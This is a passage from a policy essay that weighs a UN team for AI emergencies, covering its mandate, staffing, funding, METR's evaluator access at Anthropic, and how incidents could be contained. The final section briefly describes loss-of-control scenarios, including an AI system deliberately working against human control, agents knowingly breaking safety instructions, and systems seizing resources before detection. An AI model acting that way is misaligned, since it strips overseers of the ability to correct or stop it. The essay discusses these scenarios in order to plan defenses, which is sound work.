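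Chatham House doesn't want to rely on the UN for the hands-on work because it considers forums that need consensus too slow for an emergency. It would instead put rapid-response teams in the network of national AI institutes, starting with allies that already share intelligence. It also wants governments to pass domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse. Those powers may be the most valuable part of the proposal. If American law let an official order a developer to search its records within hours, that official could give a UN team's request legal force.

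### Ebola in 2014

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is the best test of whether authority granted in advance leads to quick action. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General can declare an international health emergency after hearing from a committee of experts, and no government can veto the declaration. It doesn't compel states to act, but it signals that the WHO thinks they should.

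| Date (2014) | Event | Days since the first public report |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | The WHO publishes its first report of Ebola in Guinea | 0 |
| 21 June | The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warns that the epidemic is out of control | 90 |
| 8 August | The WHO declares an international emergency | 138 |
| 17 September | Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon proposes a UN mission | 178 |
| 18 September | The Security Council calls the epidemic a threat to international peace and security | 179 |
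| 19 September | The General Assembly welcomes the mission | 180 |
| 29 September | The mission sets up its headquarters in Ghana | 190 |

By the time of the declaration, Ebola had killed more than 900 people. It went on to kill more than 11,000.

The WHO had the legal power to declare an emergency throughout those 138 days. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June but hesitated, partly because it might anger the affected countries and damage their economies. In 2015 an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, found the delay unjustifiable. It also found that warnings from experienced staff had either not reached the organisation's leaders or not persuaded them. The panel recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that the Director-General would no longer have to choose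 between declaring a full emergency and declaring none.

Creating the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) was much faster. The Assembly passed its resolution two days after Ban's proposal, even though it had never set up a mission like it. Agreement was unusually easy because the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked for help, thousands of people had died, and no large country had a reason to object. An AI emergency that began in an American or Chinese laboratory might meet none of these conditions in its first week.

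The mission's performance shows the risks of improvising. Stocking's panel credited UNMEER with high-level political leadership but thought it coordinated work on the ground less well, bypassing some of the arrangements that relief organisations already used. The panel advised against creating a full UN mission in future health emergencies. A second panel, appointed by Ban and chaired by former Tanzanian president Jakaya Kikwete, also preferred a clear chain of command through existing bodies. The WHO set up a permanent health emergencies programme in 2016.

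Supporters of a coordination team can cite those findings in favour of permanent staff, and I think they would be right to.

The epidemic is weaker evidence for standing authority, because the official who had that authority was afraid of offending governments. A coordinator would feel the same pressure before naming an American or Chinese model. The working design's middle alert level and written reasons for not activating the team would make hesitation visible, but might not prevent it.

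### What a veto did in Syria

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The UN ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. Over two years it blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. The fourth attack it attributed to the government was the April 2017 release of sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun, which killed dozens of people.

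The mechanism's mandate had to be renewed every year. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out. It vetoed another renewal on 16 November and a 30-day extension on 17 November, although 12 of the Council's 15 members voted for the extension. The mechanism then closed. Russia said the mechanism's methods were flawed, but in effect one state had ended an investigation into its ally.

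A separate OPCW fact-finding mission, set up by the organisation's Director-General in 2014, continued to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not by whom. It may have survived because it assigned no blame, or because its existence never depended on a Council vote. The first explanation supports the draft mandate, which keeps the team from assigning blame, and the second supports a legal basis outside the Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers. This restored the lost function through a treaty body where no member has a veto, but getting the authority took seven months, and publishing the first findings took almost two more years.

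If governments did want the Council to create a coordination team, they should at least avoid a mandate that needs annual renewal. A permanent member could block a renewal on its own, but it would need the Council's agreement to close a team whose mandate had no end date.

### The November vote and a new Secretary-General

That leaves the Assembly as the most plausible source of a mandate. Its latest vote on AI was not encouraging. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russian accounts give 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

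The draft reviews the first year of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, affirms the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of AI, and calls for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty", as РАПСИ reported. It covers only non-military uses and has little to do with emergencies. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

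Most of the stated objections were about process. The European Union said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. The United States objected to the content, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his delegation had removed the most contentious passages and that the opponents were really resisting help for developing countries and criticism of concentrated power.

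Some countries outside the Western group also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. The countries a coordination team is meant to help would also ask whether there was money for them to take part.

The vote probably exaggerates the opposition to a UN role in AI. The Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus, and many of the 57 would have been wary of any text with these sponsors. But a similar vote would not be enough to fund a team, because budget decisions need two-thirds of the states voting yes or no. Against 57 opponents, a team would need 114 supporters, 35 more than the Russian draft received. The opponents also included most of the rich countries that could lend experts.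 A majority could therefore create a team that had neither staff nor funds. A mandate would have a better chance if a mixed group of countries proposed it, perhaps including Kenya and Singapore, which have AI institutes and signed the Finnish–Norwegian call.

The Secretary-General's route is uncertain for a different reason. Guterres's successor takes over on 1 January 2027. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of successor matters a great deal for AI because so many of the UN's AI initiatives began under Guterres. On 24 November Guterres repeated his call to the Security Council for a risk management framework, but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) mentions no request for an emergency team, so his successor may not inherit a proposal for one.

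The new Secretary-General could still set up a desk in the first few months. But any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a Secretary-General's appointment or reappointment. Someone who hopes for a second term therefore has reason not to start by annoying the United States, which has already warned against a drift towards global governance.

### How much authority does a consent-based team need?

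Supporters might reply that most of this is irrelevant, because the team's experts would go only where a government invited them, as disaster teams do. That is largely correct for sending help to one country or passing on a warning.

Consent is harder to rely on when several countries are involved. In the invented emergency, if B had refused to cooperate, C's consent would not have been enough to disconnect servers in B. Governments sometimes refuse help that their people badly need. After Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in May 2008, the military government kept out most foreign aid workers for about three weeks, until Ban flew there to negotiate. If a government refused, a team that needed its consent could only warn everyone else.

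Some of the team's ordinary work could also harm a state that had not consented to it. A Level 3 grade, for example, might lead other countries to block a company's products or cut network links. The government concerned would ask who had authorised the grade. A coordinator with an Assembly mandate could cite that mandate, whereas one relying on the Secretary-General's administrative powers would depend on the Secretary-General to resist pressure from that government.

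Companies, by contrast, would worry about what happens to the files they hand over. Under a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, the UN's archives are inviolable, so a court or regulator in a country that has joined the convention can't seize them. That protection would cover files held by a team inside the Secretariat. If a university or a national institute hosted the team, lawyers would need to arrange equivalent protection, or a developer might reasonably refuse to hand over its logs.

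A consent-based team therefore needs little power over governments, but it does need three things in writing: permission to grade events without clearing the result with the states involved, legal protection for its files, and a budget that no single government can cut off. The Secretary-General could provide the first two for a team inside the Secretariat, but he or a successor could later withdraw them. Only the Assembly could provide all three and make them last longer.

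A trial would test whether this is too much authority or too little. The next Secretary-General could run a small desk for a year under existing powers and record every request it made to a government or company, how long the answer took and the reason for any refusal. If most failures came from unanswered calls or officials who didn't know the answer, a stronger mandate would make little difference. If lawyers kept replying that the desk had no standing to ask, the case for an Assembly resolution or a treaty would be much stronger. A year without an emergency might not settle the question, because governments that answer routine requests could still refuse in a crisis. The desk could learn a little more by asking the US and Chinese governments in advance whether it may contact their developers directly.

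## Who would staff the team, and who would pay?

Even a one-year trial needs someone on duty at all hours and an on-call expert who can read an AI agent's files. The UN employs few such experts and has been cutting jobs in 2026. But international organisations have found specialists quickly before, for earthquakes, reactor accidents and nerve gas, and computer security teams have their own way of doing this.

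### How other emergencies get their experts

When an earthquake or flood overwhelms a country, the UN can send a Disaster Assessment and Coordination (UNDAC) team at no cost to that country. The system dates from 1993, and teams can deploy within 12 to 48 hours at the request of the government or the UN's senior official in the country, according to *UN Disaster Assessment and Coordination (UNDAC)*, a page by Norway's civil protection agency (DSB).

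Most members are experienced disaster managers whose regular employers release them for missions and generally keep paying them. Many governments also cover their own nationals' expenses. According to *UNDAC Mission Support Partners*, from the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), more than 120 governments and organisations nominate members, and teams have deployed over 275 times. New members take an induction course of about two weeks, like the one OCHA reported from Nairobi in autumn 2024.

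UNDAC relies on employers to release staff for missions, which is easier when the disaster is in another country. If an AI emergency hit a dozen countries at once, each national AI institute would want to keep its best analyst at home. Travel would matter much less than it does for UNDAC, because an analyst can read log files from anywhere. The delays would come from getting permission and a secure connection, and the team could arrange both in advance.

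The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its watch separate from its pool of outside help. Its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna is the model for the team's round-the-clock watch. The centre brings in staff from other departments when it is activated, and it ran around the clock for 54 days after the Fukushima accident.

Outside help comes through the agency's Response and Assistance Network (RANET), in which states register experts and equipment they are willing to lend. The network dates from 2000 and had 43 countries in March 2024, according to Gulf Today (2024). Each state pays to keep its own people ready. Under a 1986 treaty on nuclear assistance, it can provide their help free or ask the country receiving it for reimbursement.

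The agency rehearses this every year. Harvey, who works there, describes a three-day exercise in March 2019 in which 39 countries and three international organisations practised requesting and offering help. The main weakness is that each lender has to approve each loan. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, registered its teams on the condition that every request goes through its own approval process. A coordination team that borrowed analysts this way might have to wait through the first night of an emergency for a ministry to approve the loan.

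The Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks has no permanent investigators. Member states nominate experts and laboratories, and the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) keeps the list, as its *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* explains. The Secretary-General can start an investigation without asking the Security Council.

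Its best-known use was in Syria in 2013. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced an investigation on 21 March, and the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström assembled a team, drawn largely from the WHO and the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague. The team waited while diplomats argued with the Syrian government over which sites it could visit. It arrived on 18 August, 150 days after the announcement. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin hit the suburbs of Damascus. The investigators reached the first site five days after the attack, despite sniper fire on the way, and Ban published their findings on 16 September.

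So experts can work very fast once they are in place, but arranging access may take far longer than recruiting them. Ban also took most of the team from organisations whose staff already worked together, rather than from the list of individuals. That suggests a coordination team should, where it can, borrow small groups from AI institutes rather than assemble strangers from 20 employers.

The list needs a lot of upkeep. In July 2026 it had 649 qualified experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter that names five staff members responsible for the mechanism. The office had held seven two-week basic courses since 2022. If each had about 16 places, as the latest did, only around one expert in six has taken the course. An earlier issue, UNODA's *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2025), reported that just 56% of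 the qualified experts were in communication with the office. It also listed AI among the fields in which the office wanted more nominations.

Computer emergency response teams are the closest match in subject. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first in November 1988, weeks after the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers. Governments, banks, universities and software companies now have their own, and many work around the clock. Since 1990 an association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), has connected such teams. It now has about 800 member teams, and existing members vouch for new ones. Each employer pays its own team's staff, and dues and conference fees fund the association.

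A coordination team could recruit most of its security analysts from these teams, and they already know whom to call. But FIRST is an American non-profit, and politics has affected its membership. It suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls, and it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022. A coordination team incorporated in the US could lose its Chinese contacts when it needed them, which is one practical reason to give it a legal base in the UN.

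| Model | Size | Training | Readiness | Who pays | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNDAC | Members from over 120 governments and organisations | Induction of about two weeks, then refreshers | 12 to 48 hours | Members' employers and governments | Employers may need their people at home |
| Nuclear emergency centre and RANET | Specialists on call in Vienna; 43 countries registered in 2024 | Yearly assistance exercise | Centre at any hour; lent teams after national approval | The agency's members; lenders or the country they help | Each loan needs the lender's approval |
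| Secretary-General's roster | 649 experts, 139 consultants, 102 laboratories | Two-week basic course; field safety course compulsory before deployment | No standing team; 150 days to enter Syria | Mostly donors, for training | Only 56% of experts in contact in 2024 |
| Response teams and FIRST | About 800 teams | Each team's own, plus shared courses | Many at any hour | Each team's employer; membership dues | Sanctions can exclude members |

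### Filling four seats around the clock

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works 40 of them, so staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people before absences. UN staff typically get 30 days' leave and about ten public holidays a year. With another 12 days for illness and training, they miss 52 of 260 working days, or 20%. At 80% availability, each seat needs 4.2 ÷ 0.8 = 5.25 people, so four seats need 21.

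If each shift overlaps with the next by half an hour so that people can hand over their cases, the number rises from 21 to between 22 and 23.

The four seats would probably go to a duty officer, an AI engineer, a security analyst and a liaison officer who can talk to hospitals and power grid control rooms. The engineer and the security analyst could also each grade an alert's severity independently, as the working design requires. Lawyers and communicators could work office hours and take turns on call, because few alerts need either within the first hour.

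The next table compares a full centre with a small core that relies on outsiders. The numbers are illustrative.

| Role | Full centre | Small core |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and deputy | 2 | 2 |
| Duty officers | 6 | 6 |
| AI engineers | 5 | 1 |
| Security analysts | 5 | 1 |
| Infrastructure and health liaisons | 5 | None; from the roster |
| Lawyers | 2 | 1 |
| Communicators | 2 | None; from the host's press office |
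| Roster, training and secure systems | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 12 |

The small core has only one duty officer at night, who would phone two analysts, one for AI and one for security. Partner organisations would keep these analysts on call at home. The network of AI institutes had ten founding members, so each could supply the pair for about five weeks a year. Some institutes might need to borrow the security analyst from their country's computer emergency response team.

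In an emergency, either version could temporarily fill more seats. If the full centre's 21 shift workers cancelled their leave and worked 60-hour weeks, they could fill seven seats instead of four, though probably not for more than a week or two. The nuclear centre had to keep running for almost eight weeks after the Fukushima accident, so even a full centre would need a roster of people to relieve its staff.

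The team could avoid night shifts by working from three cities where the UN has offices. If staff worked from 10 am to 6 pm local time in New York and Nairobi, and from 6 am to 2 pm in Bangkok, they would cover the whole day during New York's winter. In summer, the New York shift would start and end an hour later. People make fewer mistakes when they have slept, but this arrangement wouldn't reduce the number of staff, and it would require three secure rooms instead of one.

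Three offices would also help with regional balance. Under the UN Charter, competence comes first in hiring, but staff should also come from as many regions as possible. That is difficult with 12 people and a profession concentrated in a few countries. The team could cap the number of staff from any one country, as the Scientific Panel does. It could also pair analysts from different regions for each severity grading, so that no bloc could say its rivals had set the grade.

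A roster has to be much larger than the number of people the team expects to use. Suppose it lists 100 specialists and 56 stay in contact, the same share as on the disarmament office's list. If half of those are free in a given week, and half of their employers agree within a day to release them, the team gets 14 people. Perhaps three or four will know the kind of system that has failed. Paying a retainer to 30 people who must answer the phone might work better than listing 300 who have only agreed in principle to help.

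### Pay, and the trouble with free help

Experienced specialists at the UN in New York take home very roughly $150,000 to $190,000 a year, free of most income taxes. Leading AI companies often advertise salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for experienced research engineers, not counting shares. Some people would accept less for a job they believe in, but it is hard to persuade someone who could be building the models to work quiet night shifts instead. Engineers who spend two years waiting for alerts may also fall behind in a field that changes every few months.

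Secondment, in which an employer lends staff and usually keeps paying them, answers both worries. An engineer could come for six or twelve months and then return to a laboratory or institute. In the 1990s, however, when governments lent the UN's peacekeeping department more than a hundred military officers free of charge, most came from rich countries. Developing countries complained that the lenders were gaining influence over jobs that should have been open to everyone. In 1997 the General Assembly restricted such loans to very specialised skills that the UN lacks and to urgent, temporary needs.

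AI engineers would probably qualify for that exception, but duty officers would not. A team outside the Secretariat could ignore the rule, but it would face the same complaint. One remedy is a fund that pays the salaries of engineers from poorer countries while they serve on the team, so that staff don't come only from governments that can afford to lend them.

### Whom could anyone trust with the files?

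Engineers from AI companies would be the most useful people to borrow, but they are also the hardest to trust because most own shares in their employer. They could profit from a rival's public failure and lose a great deal from their own company's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A coordination team would have to extend that rule to competitors, which would exclude almost anyone now working at a leading developer. It is probably better to keep those engineers off the team and let them answer its questions as their company's contacts. Former employees could join once they had sold their shares.

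The Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, but an analyst who will return to a national institute next year still has a reason to please the people who decide on promotions there. Recusal helps in easy cases, such as when an event began in the analyst's own country. But if an event involved American or Chinese models, recusal would exclude many of the people who understand those models best. The team could instead let such an analyst explain the evidence while two others decide on the grade.

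Countries may also refuse particular people. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors. A coordination team could ask governments each year which people on the roster they would refuse, since objections are easier to deal with before an emergency.

Governments grant security clearances for their own secrets, and access to UN documents marked "strictly confidential" doesn't entitle anyone to see American or Chinese classified files. Some staff on loan would hold clearances from home, so an American analyst might know something about an attack that the law forbids telling a Kenyan colleague. The simplest rule would be for the team to accept only information that everyone on shift may see and to ask governments to remove the rest, though they would sometimes remove too much.

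The draft mandate already bars the team from holding passwords to confidential company systems. Its analysts could work from copies of logs, or watch a shared screen while the victim's staff type the commands. Both methods are slower than logging in directly, but an analyst who never controlled a hospital's network can't become a suspect when something else in it breaks.

### METR inside Anthropic

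The best recent evidence on outside experts in an AI company comes from METR, the non-profit evaluator that also reviewed the Hugging Face breach. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

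METR's first major assessment under this kind of access examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 working hours, while four seats over a 72-hour emergency come to 288. With about a quarter of the working hours, and three days instead of eleven weeks, the coordination team would need a much narrower question, such as whether the agents are still running.

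METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic had seen that evidence and were still quite unsure how to interpret it.

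A coordination team could work with such redactions. A hospital that receives a warning needs to know what to disconnect, not how a developer trains its models. In the invented emergency, the list of stolen accounts would not have helped a competitor. But if a company can decide during a crisis what counts as sensitive, its lawyers will be tempted to include anything embarrassing. The categories of sensitive information should therefore be narrow, and the company should agree in advance that they never include signs of an attack.

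*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But it takes no money from AI companies, although it accepts large amounts of free use of their models. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

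The criticism about revocable authority seems right, and it would also apply to a consent-based UN team. The criticism about social ties is harder to act on. Most people who understand frontier models have trained, worked or lived alongside the people who build them, so a rule as strict as those for accountants might leave nobody to hire. Disclosing these ties and assigning a second analyst from another country would give weaker protection, but a small team could do both.

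METR's staff could also help a coordination team without joining it. They already have working laptops inside a company, so nobody would need to negotiate their access during an emergency. If their agreement allowed it, the duty officer could ask them to confirm or deny one fact within the hour. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence. A clause on emergency questions would fit in that proposal.

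However, outside organisations that hold secrets attract thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive (METR, 2026). METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, background checks, code names for unreleased models, and practice interviews in which new staff learn to deflect awkward questions. A UN team with files from several companies and governments would be a more attractive target than METR, and would need at least these protections before it accepted any logs.

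### Asking a poor organisation for money

New posts are hard to get at the UN. In October, Guterres proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion, $40.8 million less than this year's, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). The Secretariat has already lost 3,116 posts under UN80, his programme of reforms and savings. He now wants to downgrade 14 senior positions and move more jobs to cheaper cities, especially Nairobi.

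The shortage of cash is worse than the cuts. On 1 July the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said, "We don't have cash beyond August" (The Hitavada, *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’*, 2026). *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) reports that the United States paid $827 million in September but still owed about $4.2 billion. China has paid its regular dues in full. In autumn 2025 the Secretariat kept going by borrowing from its reserves, and then from the accounts of closed war crimes tribunals.

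This summer, the General Assembly scrapped a rule that made the UN return unspent money to member states even if they had never paid it in, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The change eases the UN's cash shortage but doesn't make member states pay their dues. In October, India still called the level of unpaid dues "unacceptably high", according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

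A coordination team would cost little compared with these sums. The estimate below assumes $250,000 a year for each employee, including pension and benefits, plus another 50% for premises, secure equipment, exercises and roster training. The small core would also pay $1 million to the partners that supply on-call analysts, or about $9,600 for each week an analyst is on call.

| | Small core and roster | Full centre |
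|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 12 | 31 |
| People awake at 3 am | 1 | 4 |
| Salaries and benefits | $3.0 million | $7.8 million |
| Other costs | $2.5 million | $3.9 million |
| Total a year | $5.5 million | $11.6 million |
| Share of the proposed 2027 budget | 0.17% | 0.35% |

The full centre would cost more than a quarter of what Guterres hopes to save next year, which would draw scrutiny from delegates who have just abolished 3,000 jobs. Private money is easier to find. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to run the full centre for six years.

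Regular budget funding would entitle the team to a share of every member's dues, but the money might not arrive. A hiring freeze is especially damaging to a 24-hour service. If the team lost a fifth of its 21 shift workers, it could staff three seats around the clock but not four. The small core would lose its night cover if two of its six duty officers left.

Relying on donors carries its own risk. The disarmament office's courses are a mild example. Canada contributed to every training course in the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, so a change in Canadian policy could hurt the whole programme. AI companies could easily afford to fund the whole team, but a team that depended on their money would struggle to convince anyone that it judged their failures fairly. They might reasonably pay for exercises through a fund that somebody else controls.

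The safest start would be a trust fund that collects three years' costs, about $16.5 million for the small core, before the team hires anyone. Ten donors could give $1.65 million each, and none would be allowed to provide more than a fifth of the total. The Assembly could then move the duty officers' salaries into the regular budget if the team proved useful. For at least those three years, no single government could cut off the budget, which would meet the previous section's condition.

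### A small core or a full centre?

The full centre could respond faster because its engineer is already awake and has worked with the duty officer before, which might save an hour in a night-time emergency. It can also make its own first judgement, while the small core has to trust whichever institute is on call.

On most nights, though, the engineer would have no incident to handle. Depending on how one counts, roughly 20 breaches by AI agents in 2026 are publicly known, or about one every two and a half weeks. If each had occupied the engineer and the security analyst for ten hours, those two seats would have been idle about 97% of the time. Routine reading and exercises would fill some of that time, but good engineers would still leave for lack of real work.

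The number of alerts could rise quickly if more countries require companies to report near misses. A coordination team might then receive several cases a day, most of them trivial, and someone with technical expertise would need to look at each one. The partners would soon lose patience if the team woke an analyst in Tokyo or Ottawa for every case.

A small core could keep records for a year to find out which version is needed. The team could log how many cases needed an analyst at night and how long the analyst took to start work. It could also place unannounced test calls, perhaps two a month. If about one case a week needs an analyst at night, and analysts open the file within 30 minutes in nine calls out of ten, the full centre would be a waste of money. If cases arrive every night, or one call in three goes unanswered, the team needs its own engineers on shift.

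Before hiring anyone, the organisers should ask the institutes whether their analysts may work on cases involving their own country's companies, and whether they may share their findings with a UN desk. If most say no, the on-call rota won't work, and the team would have to employ its own AI engineers from the start, at UN salaries.

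## Could an international team help contain a fast-moving incident?

Even with experts on call, a UN team might act too late. The working design allows 15 minutes to open a case, two hours to verify it, 30 minutes to grade it and an hour to notify people. A warning could take 3 hours and 45 minutes to go out even if everyone meets these targets. By then an AI emergency might be over or too large for anyone to contain.

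The force of this objection depends on the length of the window for useful action, which runs from the first sign that somebody could report until nobody can prevent further harm. The team can help contain an incident only if a warning reaches someone who can act before the window closes. In the Hugging Face breach, the company detected the intrusion around 13 July and OpenAI stopped its tests on 20 July, so the window was about seven days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly about three days after detecting it, whereas the team would have used less than four hours of the window, so calling the team earlier would have saved far more time than making the team faster.

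### Two plans for loss of control

In July 2025, RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The study divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment, and identifies gaps in each. It defines loss of control more narrowly than the Scientific Panel does, covering only general-purpose AI and consequences that could be catastrophic.

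They found no consensus about which capabilities or warning signs matter most for detection. Governments depend on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks. Companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for escalating to an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain an AI system, and containment may fail altogether if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The last finding supports the second half of the objection, since no team can help much with an incident that people detect too late.

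Somani and colleagues make twelve recommendations. Developers should write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should agree on a definition and criteria for detection, track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. Only one of the twelve explicitly mentions international coordination, and it doesn't propose a new body. Most of the work would take place inside companies and national governments, before any incident.

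Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework concentrates on what happens after detection. It separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible ones, it offers no response plan, only ways to prevent them, such as giving power stations physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass.

Serious incidents can be accidental or adversarial. In an accident, AI systems might interact too quickly for people to oversee them, or people might depend on a system too heavily to switch it off. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control. Gruetzemacher argues that accidents need circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. American stock exchanges have one that halts trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Adversarial incidents need deliberate escalation,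 in which officials approve each harsher step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The responses differ because an adversary adapts, whereas an accident tends to stop once somebody disconnects the systems from each other.

If that is right, the team's slowness matters least in an accident, where a machine should act first. Escalation leaves more time for phone calls, though Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions.

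Real cases may not fit either category. The 1,200 agents exchanging messages at OpenAI looked like an interaction that had run out of control, but the Panel's concern about agents that knowingly break safety instructions suggests an adversary. Gruetzemacher admits that the framework lacks a method for telling the two apart. The mildest response to both is to isolate the affected system, so responders can start before they know which kind of incident they face.

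Gruetzemacher also says that one of the framework's most significant limitations is that it doesn't discuss international coordination. No country could manage a widespread incident without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. A coordination team might provide some of the coordination needed, but the framework doesn't establish that it would.

### Where somebody can stop an incident

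| Point | Who controls it | What they can stop | What may continue | Help they may need from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trains or runs the model | Its own tests, training runs and customer accounts | Copies that other people have downloaded | Evidence from victims that its model is involved |
| Cloud provider | The company that rents out the machines, and its customer | Activity on those machines | Activity that moves to another provider | A list of the machines to disconnect |
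| Affected network | The victim's own staff | Access to the victim's systems | Attacks on everyone else | Signs to search for, and sometimes analysts |
| National infrastructure | Internet and power companies, often under government orders | Traffic or electricity across a region | Activity in other countries | Matching action by neighbours, and help restarting services |

Responses become much more disruptive towards the bottom of the table. Gruetzemacher's lowest class of response disrupts at most one data centre, the middle class restricts networks or many data centres, and the highest shuts down power and other critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expects few cases in between, because an incident that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many. Unless regulators intervene heavily, only developers are likely to be able to keep an adversarial incident in the lowest class.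 A UN team therefore has the least to contribute in the lowest class, where it is best to stop an incident.

Control of a system can also be divided between a cloud provider and its customer. According to Fortune, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a system that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure. A provider in that position might see nothing wrong until a victim contacted it.

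Some steps, such as finding out who operates a server, are difficult without another country's help. The Future Society points out that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, and a foreign government would know even less. Formal legal requests are far too slow. In 2013, a presidential review group estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a foreign request for records. But if a customer breaks a cloud provider's rules, the provider can usually disconnect them without waiting for a court. A coordination team would do better to ask a provider to look at particular machines than to ask for the customer's name.

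The team could also help warn further victims. A developer may have only a list of numerical internet addresses that its agents contacted. Each country's cybersecurity agency can often match those addresses to a hospital or a ministry, and it knows whom to call there. The team could divide the list by country and send each agency its share, which could protect people within hours.

Keeping services running by hand depends more on local staff. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. Foreign engineers could hardly have arrived in time. They could have helped later, as American investigators did when they visited to study the attack. They could also help another country check beforehand whether its crews could restore power by hand.

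### Minutes, weeks and models that nobody can recall

| | Minutes | Weeks | A model anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | Automated systems fail in a chain | Agents move from one victim to another | Attackers run their own copies |
| What coordination could add during the incident | Almost nothing | Link victims with the developer, warn likely targets, get servers disconnected | Share signs of attack, find fixes, ask websites to stop offering the model |
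| What it could add later | Warn other users of the same software, help restart services | Find remaining victims | Keep the warnings up to date |
| What only preparation can provide | Circuit breakers, manual controls | Useful logs, contact points, authority to act at night | Testing before release, secure networks, backups |

An international team would be too slow to help contain an incident that lasts only minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in July 2024 after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. A UN team could not have verified the fault and warned anyone in that time. Computers that were switched off or used other software were unaffected.

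Foreign help can matter during recovery, even when an incident moves too fast for people to contain. When the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed within seconds on 28 April 2025, automatic equipment cut the connection to France before people could react. Operators later used power from France and Morocco to help restart the Spanish grid, which took until early the next morning. This wasn't an AI incident, and the operators didn't need the UN because they already worked together. In an AI incident, a coordination team would be more useful to a distant country that ran the same faulty software as other affected countries but had no such partners.

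Truby worries more about panic and a breakdown of trust between governments, which could outlast a ten-minute failure by days. These are good reasons to have a trusted public voice and open phone lines after the incident, but they have nothing to do with containing it.

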